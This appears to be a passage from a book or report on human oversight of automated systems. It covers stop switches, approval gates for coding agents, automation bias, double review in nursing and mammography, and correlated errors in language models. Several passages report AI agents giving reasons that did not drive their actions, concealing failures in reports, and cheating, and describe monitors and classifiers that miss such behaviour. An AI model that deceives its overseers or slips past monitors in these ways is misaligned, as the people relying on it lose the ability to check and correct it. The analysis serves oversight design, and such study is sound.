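If P(*h*) starts at 0, it stays at 0 whatever the person does. Suppose designers give a benefits system two possible goals, recovering all overpayments or recovering only large ones, and treat its income records as certain. The claimant with the false income of 62,400 appears to owe a large sum, so an order to repay looks right under both goals. The system assigns zero probability to the record being false, so when an employee tries to stop the order, it can only treat the attempt as the employee's mistake.

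Designers could try to prevent this by giving the machine a wider range of starting beliefs. That would help with errors they can foresee, but safety would still depend on whether the range included the truth. Carey argues instead for machines that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly. The cutout switches on flight 302 had this advantage. MCAS issued its third command as before, but the switches had disconnected the motor, so the stabiliser did not move. But such a module can guarantee only the halt. People still have to make the halted condition safe and keep a system with broad access from tampering with the module.

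### When a stop helps

Stopping a system is most useful when most of the harm would come from its later actions and nothing gets worse while it is stopped. For example, if an agent is deleting emails, stopping it keeps the remaining messages intact. A stop is poorly suited to an aircraft in flight, because something has to keep controlling it. Many administrative systems fall in between and need a partial stop, such as one that blocks new repayment orders but lets benefit payments continue.

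Restarting should be a separate decision, made after somebody has found and corrected the flaw. A suspended agent resumes with the same working text, memory and plan, so an instruction it had lost before the halt will still be missing.

People do not have to be sure that something is wrong before they stop a system. Suppose halting a payroll program for an hour costs a company 500 euros, while letting it run with a flaw would cause 20,000 euros of avoidable damage in that time. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is above 500 / 20,000, or 2.5%. If halting is dangerous or very expensive, the threshold is much higher, and the operator needs better evidence and a plan for what happens after the system stops.

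## Asking a person to approve an action

An approval gate avoids the delay of a stop button because the system waits for approval before it acts. The amount of harm it prevents therefore depends mainly on how often the person approving actions spots a bad one.

### How a gate works

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a typical approval step in its manual mode. When the agent proposes a command, such as one to delete a folder, the software shows it to the user. If the user approves, the software runs the command and gives the agent the result. If the user refuses, the agent has to find another way or ask what to do. Users can also write rules that allow certain commands to run without approval each time.

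The software that carries out the actions has to enforce the wait for approval, because context compaction can remove an instruction to ask first. Software gates can fail too. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes building an approval queue for decisions an agent wasn't allowed to make alone. An audit later found that some scripts skipped the queue when a required component was missing, so the system could report an approval while the action bypassed the person. Jarmak recommends disabling each part of a gate in turn, in an isolated environment, and checking that a refused action can't run by any other route.

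### Automation bias and rare errors

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. People overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. They may miss signs of an error or assume that the system's judgment is better than their own. A preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias.

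Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably.

Errors are especially easy to miss when they are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's commands is dangerous, and a user needs 20 seconds to read each one properly. The user would spend more than five and a half hours reading to catch one dangerous command. Someone who approves everything unread makes the right decision 999 times out of 1,000, and nothing in that experience suggests a need to slow down. Jarmak accordingly attributes shallow review more to the time and effort of checking than to a lack of diligence. In five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which Jarmak cites, people checked AI answers more when checking was easier or when a mistake would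 have worse consequences.

If an agent is nearly always right, a careful reviewer will approve nearly everything, so a high approval rate doesn't prove automation bias. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, researchers have to show them an action known to be wrong.

### Anthropic's test with a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports such a test. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

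Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind its "auto mode", an AI model that checks actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic published the two totals and the number of cases in which only one side blocked the command, and the remaining figures follow from those:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
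|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If either a tester or the classifier could have vetoed a command, 943 would have been blocked. That is only six more than the classifier blocked alone, because the testers rarely caught what it had missed.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers' drop fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The group that reached 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start.

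The testers were being evaluated and were not working on their own projects. Developers in their daily work might read more closely because their own files are at risk, or less closely because nobody is evaluating them. The 13.6% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many dangerous commands they catch. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers.

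In its usage data, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed permission checks.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is limited because users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different jobs, and because an AI model graded the harm.

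The classifier also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that anyone who carefully checks every action would arguably be worse off with the classifier. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems in live use).

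### Overseers of a discriminatory AI

The testers in Anthropic's study accepted too much, but people who often reject a system's advice can also fail to correct its main flaw. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) observed this in an experiment on hiring and lending (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan of 100 units, saw it grow to 300 and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted which applicants would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. A "fair" version left out both characteristics.

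Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some got advice from the generic AI, some from the fair AI and some from neither. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as often as the fair one. They favoured women and Germans without AI, but discriminated against women and Italians when using the generic AI. The fair AI removed the gender difference but not the bias by nationality.

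*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports that participants still often went against the AI's advice, choosing an applicant only about 55% of the time even when the AI had graded that person two points higher. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The advice had a modest influence on each choice, but over thousands of choices that was enough to turn a preference for women into discrimination against them.

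The participants' independence did not lead to better choices either. Bankers with the generic AI picked applicants who repaid 109.8 units on average, about the same as the 109.1 for bankers without AI. If they had followed every recommendation, the average would have been 119.8. The AI's advantage may be overstated, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants. Still, a company that counts how often its staff override an AI would learn little about whether they override it in the right cases.

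In interviews afterwards, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab (2025), the JRC team's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for reviewers who see a short profile, can't investigate further and never learn how their choices turned out, but reviewers with better information might do better.

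People may follow biased advice more closely when they have no reason of their own to prefer another candidate. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which the qualified candidates had equal credentials and participants' choices mirrored the bias in simulated AI suggestions.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Evidence from real decisions comes from the US state of Michigan, whose unemployment agency used an automated system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the system decided many cases by itself and referred others to an investigator. The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that the claimants had not appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

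| Who made the original finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Overall, the agency reversed about 70% of the findings and was refunding $20.8 million, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases, described in Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

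Findings that involved an investigator held up much better, but the investigators may not have caused the whole difference. The agency had not assigned cases to them at random, so the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. The investigators may also have had better information. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) explains that cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant. Someone who talks to the claimant can learn facts missing from the computer's records, unlike someone who only approves the result on a screen.

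Even so, the agency reversed nearly 10,000 findings that an investigator had handled. In most of these cases, the claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later discovered that the claimant had not earned them during the weeks of the claim. An investigator who compared the quarterly total with the employer's report would have found that the figures matched, because the mistake was in assigning the wages to the wrong weeks.

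In August 2015, Michigan stopped deciding unemployment fraud cases by computer alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) reports that a federal lawsuit settlement later codified the change.

### What the approver cannot see

Even a careful reviewer can't judge facts the system doesn't show. In one incident at Anthropic, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent searched for jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to somebody else. An approval prompt that showed only the delete command and a job number would look the same whether or not the agent had found the right job.

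Anthropic's classifier has a similar blind spot by design. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the documents and search results the agent has read. This prevents the agent's explanations from leading the classifier to a bad decision, and it keeps out instructions hidden in the documents. But Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier therefore can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

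Showing a human approver the agent's explanation doesn't necessarily help, because the explanation depends on the same state as the action. If a company's records contain a false account number for a supplier, the agent will put that number in both the payment and its explanation. The two will match, and a second approver looking at the same screen will see the same match.

Explanations can also be misleading. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that had not driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. They warn that training could make this worse. If developers treat every approval as a sign of success, approvals from tired users may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues have not measured this effect.

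### When an approval goes out of date

An approval that was right when a person gave it can be wrong by the time the system acts on it. Suppose an agent asks to pay an invoice for 5,000 euros. At 4 pm a manager checks the order and the delivery note, finds both correct and approves the payment, which is due to go out at midnight. At 6 pm the supplier cancels the invoice because the goods were faulty. The manager made no mistake, but the agent will still pay money the company does not owe.

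The risk grows with the delay. If the chance that a relevant fact changes in any given hour is *r*, the chance that at least one change occurs within *t* hours is

**1 − (1 − *r*)^*t***

If the facts behind a request have a 1% chance of changing each hour, an approval that waits eight hours before the agent acts has a 7.7% chance of being out of date. If the agent acts within five minutes, the chance is below 0.1%. A request can also go out of date before the decision if it sits in a queue overnight, because it describes the previous evening's facts. A slow, thorough review can therefore catch more errors in the request, but it also gives the facts more time to change.

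The effect of a command can change after a person approves it. For example, a person may approve deleting a folder of old backups, and a colleague may save a new file there before the deletion runs. The command itself may also change. In Jarmak's faulty queue, nothing reliably checked that the system ran the command the person had reviewed.

An approval is safer if it covers one exact action and expires after a set time. For a payment, it could name the amount, the account and the invoice. For a software release, Jarmak suggests showing the approver the digest of the exact version, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anybody alters them. Any change to the action would then require a new approval. These measures ensure that the system does what the person approved, but they don't reveal whether a supplier has cancelled an invoice, so the facts must be checked again just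 before the payment goes out.

Designers also have to decide what the agent may do while it waits. If it continues with related work, it may take steps that depend on approval before a refusal arrives. If it stops all work, one unclear case can hold up unrelated tasks. Jarmak recommends specifying in advance which actions each request puts on hold.

### Reviewing plans instead of steps

One response to approval fatigue is to have people approve the agent's plan instead of each step. GitLab, which sells a software development platform, argues that the most valuable checkpoint often comes before an agent starts building. Once the agent has written the code, the main decisions about approach and scope have already been made, and a reviewer who finds small errors will rarely reverse a bad plan. GitLab suggests that a person approve the approach, the criteria for success and the unusual cases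 the work must handle, after which the later review can be lighter.

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single commands, which suggests that they do engage with plans. However, a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous plans people catch. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. But a reviewer can't tell from a plan whether a later command will contain a wrong value. Plan review is therefore useful for catching wrong goals and missing steps, but it can't replace a check on an irreversible action.

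### Giving approvers independent evidence

Approvers can find a flaw in the system's state only if they have information from outside the system, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County did. To check the supplier payment, an approver could call the supplier at a number from an earlier contract.

In software, some of this evidence can come from tests. Jarmak suggests rehearsing both a database change and its reversal on representative data. A reviewer can learn more from such a test than from a longer explanation, provided the test does not rest on the agent's own mistake. If an agent wrongly believes that prices include tax, it may write both the program and the tests on that assumption, and all the tests will pass despite the error.

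Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the agent's proposal, so that it doesn't anchor their thinking. An experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with 199 participants, which Jarmak cites, supports such measures. Interventions that made people think before accepting an AI's answer reduced overreliance where explanations had not. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited most. However, participants gave the most effective interventions the worst ratings, so an employer who chooses approval screens by user satisfaction may reject the most effective ones.

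### Asking only about high-stakes actions

If people can read only a limited number of requests carefully, it makes sense to save their attention for actions that could do serious damage. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which people reviewed only the cases an automated monitor had flagged. This improved detection by about 15% over reviewing everything, with the false alarm rate held at 1%. The agents were misbehaving covertly in a test setting, so the gain may differ in ordinary work.

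Anthropic's earlier evaluation shows how much a filter could change what reviewers see. Its classifier missed 17% of the real unwanted actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and the classifier performs equally well on them:

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a person | 83 | about 400 |
| Run without review | 17 | about 99,500 |

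The person would receive about 480 requests instead of 100,000, and roughly one in six would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000, so reading each request would be worth the effort. However, 17 of the 100 dangerous actions would run without anybody seeing them. That is still better than relying on a person who blocks 13.6% of dangerous commands, but it would be worse if the person being replaced would have caught more than 83 of the 100.

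Auto mode usually returns a blocked action to the agent, which looks for a safer way. It switches to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This interrupts the user less often but also gives them less practice in judging risky commands. Jarmak raises a similar concern that people who see only rare anomalies may lose their sense of how the system normally behaves.

A filter can also fail because of the flaw it is supposed to catch. If an agent's notes describe a live customer database as a test copy, deleting it looks low-stakes, and a filter that relies on those notes will let the deletion through without approval. It is safer to base the rule on what a command can do and which systems the agent can reach. Requiring approval for every database deletion would produce some unnecessary requests when the database really is a test copy, but the rule would still apply when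 the agent is wrong about which database it is deleting.

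## Requiring a second reviewer

A second reviewer can refuse a bad action that the first reviewer approved. This helps less if both people often miss the same errors. The second review may add little if they rely on the same record or both tend to trust the machine.

### The arithmetic of two reviewers

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of the errors in a system's results. If they fail independently, so that one reviewer's miss makes the other's neither more nor less likely, the share of errors that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%.

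Reviewers are rarely this independent. A correlation, *ρ*, measures how far their misses overlap. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors. When each reviewer misses a share *m*,

**share missed by both = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)**

If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both reviewers miss 12% of errors (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12), three times as many as if they were independent. When one reviewer misses an error, the other also misses it 60% of the time instead of 20%.

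Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 35%. Each misses 20% overall. Working independently, they both miss (0.05² + 0.35²) / 2 = 6.25% of all errors, compared with 4% if their misses were uncorrelated.

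A shared source has a larger effect. If 30% of the errors are in a source that both reviewers rely on, and neither can detect them there, both reviewers miss all of those errors. If each reviewer independently misses 20% of the rest, the total share missed by both is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.328, or 32.8%.

| | One reviewer misses | Both reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 20% | 4% |
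| Correlation of 0.5 | 20% | 12% |
| 30% of errors hidden in a shared source | 44% | 32.8% |

A third independent reviewer would lower the last figure only to 30.6%, and no number of further reviewers could bring it below 30%.

The false pay period in the benefits example is an error of this kind. Two employees reviewing the repayment order can both correctly confirm the arithmetic, but their screens don't show that the claimant is paid monthly. Their signatures also make the order look more reliable than it is.

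### Programs that failed together

Engineers have tried to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the computer uses the result that most versions agree on. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and determined whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object.

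Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of an extra program that had already been through several million.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

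Several students had made the same mistakes. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, but more than one student forgot 180°. Knight and Leveson had told the students not to discuss the project, and the shared faults they had examined so far affected programs from both universities. The students seem to have made these mistakes independently, in the same difficult parts of the problem.

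A second program was still worth having. The published counts imply that an average program failed about 700 times in a million tests, while both programs in an average pair failed on the same test about 13 times. If their failures had been independent, that would have happened less than once. Knight and Leveson conclude that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but they do not dismiss it. They also caution that the result may not extend to other programs. Theirs were short, with no more than about 1,000 lines each.

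All 27 students wrote their programs from the same specification, which researchers had carefully corrected beforehand. If the specification had contained a wrong launch rule, every program would probably have included it, and comparing their outputs would have shown no disagreement.

### Two people at one screen

People who monitor an automated system together can also share a tendency to rely on it. Skitka's *Automation*, a research report for NASA, compared 48 students who worked alone with 48 pairs in a simple flight simulator. An automated aid prompted them to respond to events such as a gauge entering its red zone. In each session, the aid missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

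On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either number. Telling participants that they had to verify every instruction, or displaying the word "Verify" beside it, also made no significant difference. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but it did not help people notice unannounced events.

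The correct information was always on the screen, so a false source did not limit the pairs. In another experiment in the same report, people without the aid missed an average of only 0.18 of six such events, compared with 2.44 for people who had it. People with the aid evidently looked at the gauges less carefully.

The experiment may underestimate what a good second reviewer can do. The co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems, only the pilot could press the response buttons, and the participants were students. In addition, a result that is not statistically significant doesn't prove that the second person had no effect.

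A second reviewer can make matters worse if each person counts on the other. Skitka cites research in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of errors alone but 35% when a colleague is also checking. If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 0.1225 + 0.5 × 0.2275 = 0.236, or nearly 24% of errors, compared with 20% for one person with sole responsibility.

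### Nurses checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's records to identify errors, without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

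Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and the nurses nearly always did one. But in 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning one nurse had shared information that could influence the other, for instance by reading out the dose she had calculated. Only 36 checks, or 1.0%, were independent.

The required checks had no detectable benefit. The odds of an error with a complete double check were 0.89 times the odds without one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the data are compatible with a moderate benefit or a slight harm. The comparison group was small, since only 231 of these doses had no complete double check.

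The policy did not require a double check for another 1,577 doses, but nurses chose to do one for 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416 doses. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have asked for, perhaps because something about the dose seemed unusual. More careful nurses may also ask for more checks, in which case the check itself may not explain the difference. Westbrook and colleagues could not measure how well independent checking works because only 36 of the required checks were independent.

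The wider evidence is also limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors more than single checks. Only three of the studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

Two people sometimes check a step that contains an error and still miss it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors had already occurred but could still have been corrected when the nurses began their double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient, and in 14 of these cases the nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

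Routine helps to explain this. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a nurse questioned why she should repeat the whole check for a dose that had not changed in three shifts, since "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". She would usually be correct, but if the patient's weight or condition has changed since Wednesday, a nurse who reasons this way will skip the second check that could reveal it.

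Double checks also take time. In the children's hospital, each took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. Most of that time went into checks that were not independent.

### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast cancer screening provides better evidence for a second reviewer. In the Dutch programme, two radiologists examine every mammogram without seeing each other's opinions. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 examinations. The first reader found 616 cancers. The second found another 82 by calling back 612 more women for further tests, 530 of whom did not have cancer.

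The figures also give a rough estimate of how independent the readers were. A separate review of the images found another six cancers, and doctors diagnosed 162 more before the next screening two years later. Of these 866 known cancers, the first reader had missed 250 (29%), and both readers had missed 168 (19%). Assuming the second reader missed the same share as the first, both would have missed about 8% if their misses were independent. By the formula above, their misses had a correlation of about 0.54.

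This estimate probably makes the radiologists look less independent than they were. Some of the 162 later cancers may have been invisible or absent at the time of screening, so no reader could have found them. They are equivalent to an error in a shared source. The benefit of finding the extra 82 is also somewhat uncertain. Many were small or slow-growing tumours, and Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that some such cancers might never have made the woman ill.

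Hiding the first reader's decision affects what the second reader decides. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the screening of 1.12 million women in England, where some clinics hide the first reader's decision and others don't. When the first reader wanted to call back a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed in 74.7% of cases if they could see that decision and in 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader had found nothing suspicious, knowing this made no difference to the second reader's decision.

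Blinding had no clear effect on the number of cancers found. The comparison is imperfect because first readers also called back fewer women in clinics where the second reader was blinded. Nobody could have influenced the first readers, so those clinics must have differed in other ways. Cooper and colleagues cite an earlier Dutch comparison in which screening found 83% of cancers when readers were blinded and 76% when they were not. The Dutch programme called back every woman whose images either reader found suspicious, whereas English clinics ask further readers to settle disagreements, so the effect of blinding may depend on how a programme handles disagreements.

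Double reading may work better than the nurses' checks partly because a radiologist examines the image itself and records a decision, while a primed nurse mostly hears a colleague's result. The Dutch readers also each examined at least 10,000 mammograms a year.

### AI as one of the two readers

An AI reader might make different mistakes from a radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that compared two radiologists with one radiologist and an AI system. The radiologist and AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as the two radiologists (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), so the AI was at least about as useful as a second radiologist.

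Human readers and AI systems find partly different cancers. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, one radiologist and an AI system together flagged more cancers than two human readers, but missed 40 that the two humans had found. The researchers classed 35 of those 40 as high risk.

A second reader's findings are useful only if someone acts on them. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked for Google, reran past screenings of 45,602 women in London with a Google system in place of the second reader. Pairs of human readers then arbitrated the disputed cases under the clinics' usual rules.

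Before arbitration, the human reader and the AI together flagged about 33% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed only later, either between screenings or at the next one. Two human readers flagged about 14%. After arbitration, these figures fell to 8% and 6%, because the arbitrators rejected most of the extra cancers that the AI had found early.

The arbitrators had reasons to be sceptical. The AI also raised many false alarms, and arbitration reduced the share of healthy women called back from 11.8% to 3.2%. In 36 of the 84 overruled cancer cases that the researchers could check, the AI had marked the wrong place in the image. But in 24 others it had correctly marked the cancer and nothing else. Warren and colleagues suggest that a better explanation of the AI's findings could help arbitrators recognise such cases.

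People do not always defer to an AI's opinion. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists mammograms already marked by either another radiologist or an AI system. One of the researchers worked for the company that makes the system. After adjusting for whether the initial reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI. The radiologists were more willing to correct the AI than another radiologist. They also corrected more errors when they knew who or what had made the marks (19.1%) than when they did not (13.6%).

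Even so, final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms than the human readers and the radiologists did not remove them all. The study covered only 220 women, and far more of them had cancer than in an ordinary screening group, so its accuracy figures don't apply directly to routine work.

AI can also help decide where a second human reader is needed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. The AI system sent each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the double-reading group, with the same rate of false alarms,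 while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The results suggest that a second radiologist adds little to examinations that a good AI system rates as low-risk, though MASAI did not test the AI as an independent reader, since the radiologists used its findings.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

A company can now cheaply add another AI reviewer to almost any task. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with many versions of the same program. The six cyber security agencies accept approval by several AI agents for actions with moderate stakes. How much protection this gives depends on whether different models make different mistakes.

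Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

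Models from the same company made more similar errors, but using models from different companies did not eliminate shared errors. More accurate models tended to agree more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

These percentages cover only the questions that both models get wrong, and do not show how common such questions are. Suppose two models are both wrong on 12% of questions and give the same wrong answer to 60% of those. A program that compares their answers would then miss the error on 7.2% of all questions. On the other 4.8%, both models would be wrong but give different answers, and the disagreement would at least alert someone.

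Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models. Each grader overestimated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It often overestimated models from its own company the most. A reviewer model that makes the same mistakes as the model it reviews is therefore likely to approve them.

Newer models have replaced most of those in the study, but the link between accuracy and similar errors gives no reason to expect that progress alone will make models more independent. Later results with other tasks are mixed. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments could recognise cheating from the code and the rules, and it caught nearly every case, but Anthropic's monitors accepted the model's false description of its surroundings. An AI reviewer seems most useful when the material it receives contains evidence of the error.

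People and AI can miss problems fairly independently of each other. In Anthropic's test with a dangerous command, 110 of the 1,053 commands got past both the tester and the classifier, compared with the roughly 100 expected if their misses had been independent. But a second reviewer has to be good at the task as well as independent, and the testers caught few of the commands.

### Recital 73 of the AI Act

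According to Recital 73, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the two people who must separately verify a biometric match under Article 14(5) may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the person who operates or uses the system. The recital also states that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burdens or delays, and that an automatic log of the two verifications could be sufficient. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

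There are practical reasons for this rule. A small police station may not have two further specialists available at night, and the operator often knows the most about the footage and the search. But the operator has usually already picked one face from a list of candidates, and may find it hard to reconsider that choice impartially. If operators always confirmed their own choice, the pair would miss as many false matches as the colleague alone, which in the first example above is 20% instead of 4%.

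The colleague's judgment may not be fully independent either. "Separately" could mean that the colleague must reach a conclusion without seeing the operator's, but neither the article nor the recital expressly requires the software to hide the operator's conclusion. An operator who sends a colleague two photographs with the message "this is him, please confirm" primes the colleague to agree, just as a nurse does by reading out a dose to the person checking it.

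Even two careful reviewers who work independently can check only the evidence they have. They can notice that the face in the footage belongs to a similar-looking stranger, but not that another agency has filed the matching photograph under the wrong name. To find that error, one of them would have to check whose photograph it is, for example through fingerprints or the original file.

### What makes a second review independent

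The most useful change is often to give the second reviewer different evidence. Suppose again that 30% of a benefits agency's errors are in the income data and 70% in the rest of the calculation, and that each reviewer misses 20% of the errors in the part they check. If two employees both check the calculation, they miss 32.8% of all errors. If one checks the calculation and the other compares the income with payslips, they miss 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.2, or 20%. The second pair catches more errors because someone checks the income data, even though each error is checked only once.

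The evidence also has to have a separate origin. If the agency and the tax office both got the claimant's pay figure from the same faulty report by her employer, their records will agree and both will be wrong. A bank statement showing what she was paid would be a better test.

The second reviewer should also reach a judgment before learning the first one's. Software can enforce this by hiding the first decision until the second reviewer has entered their own. This safeguard is weaker if reviewers can switch it off, as readers in English screening clinics can. The second reviewer may still need the case file, so the agency has to separate the facts in it from the first reviewer's conclusion.

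Doing the work twice takes a lot of staff time. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that hospitals define what an independent check is, require it mainly in higher-risk situations and provide the staff to carry it out. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available colleague among the reasons nurses skip double checks.

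Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to refuse. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. An agency can make refusal easier by automatically holding an action when either reviewer objects and barring the person who proposed it from overruling the objection. In the Dutch screening programme, one radiologist's suspicion was enough to call a woman back.

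Letting either reviewer block an action means more correct actions are blocked, because independent reviewers also make independent false objections. If each wrongly rejects 5% of correct actions, together they block 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, or nearly 10%. Someone then has to settle the disagreements. The London mammography study shows that this step can remove most false alarms but also discard correct warnings, so the person who decides should look for further evidence instead of siding with the more familiar opinion.

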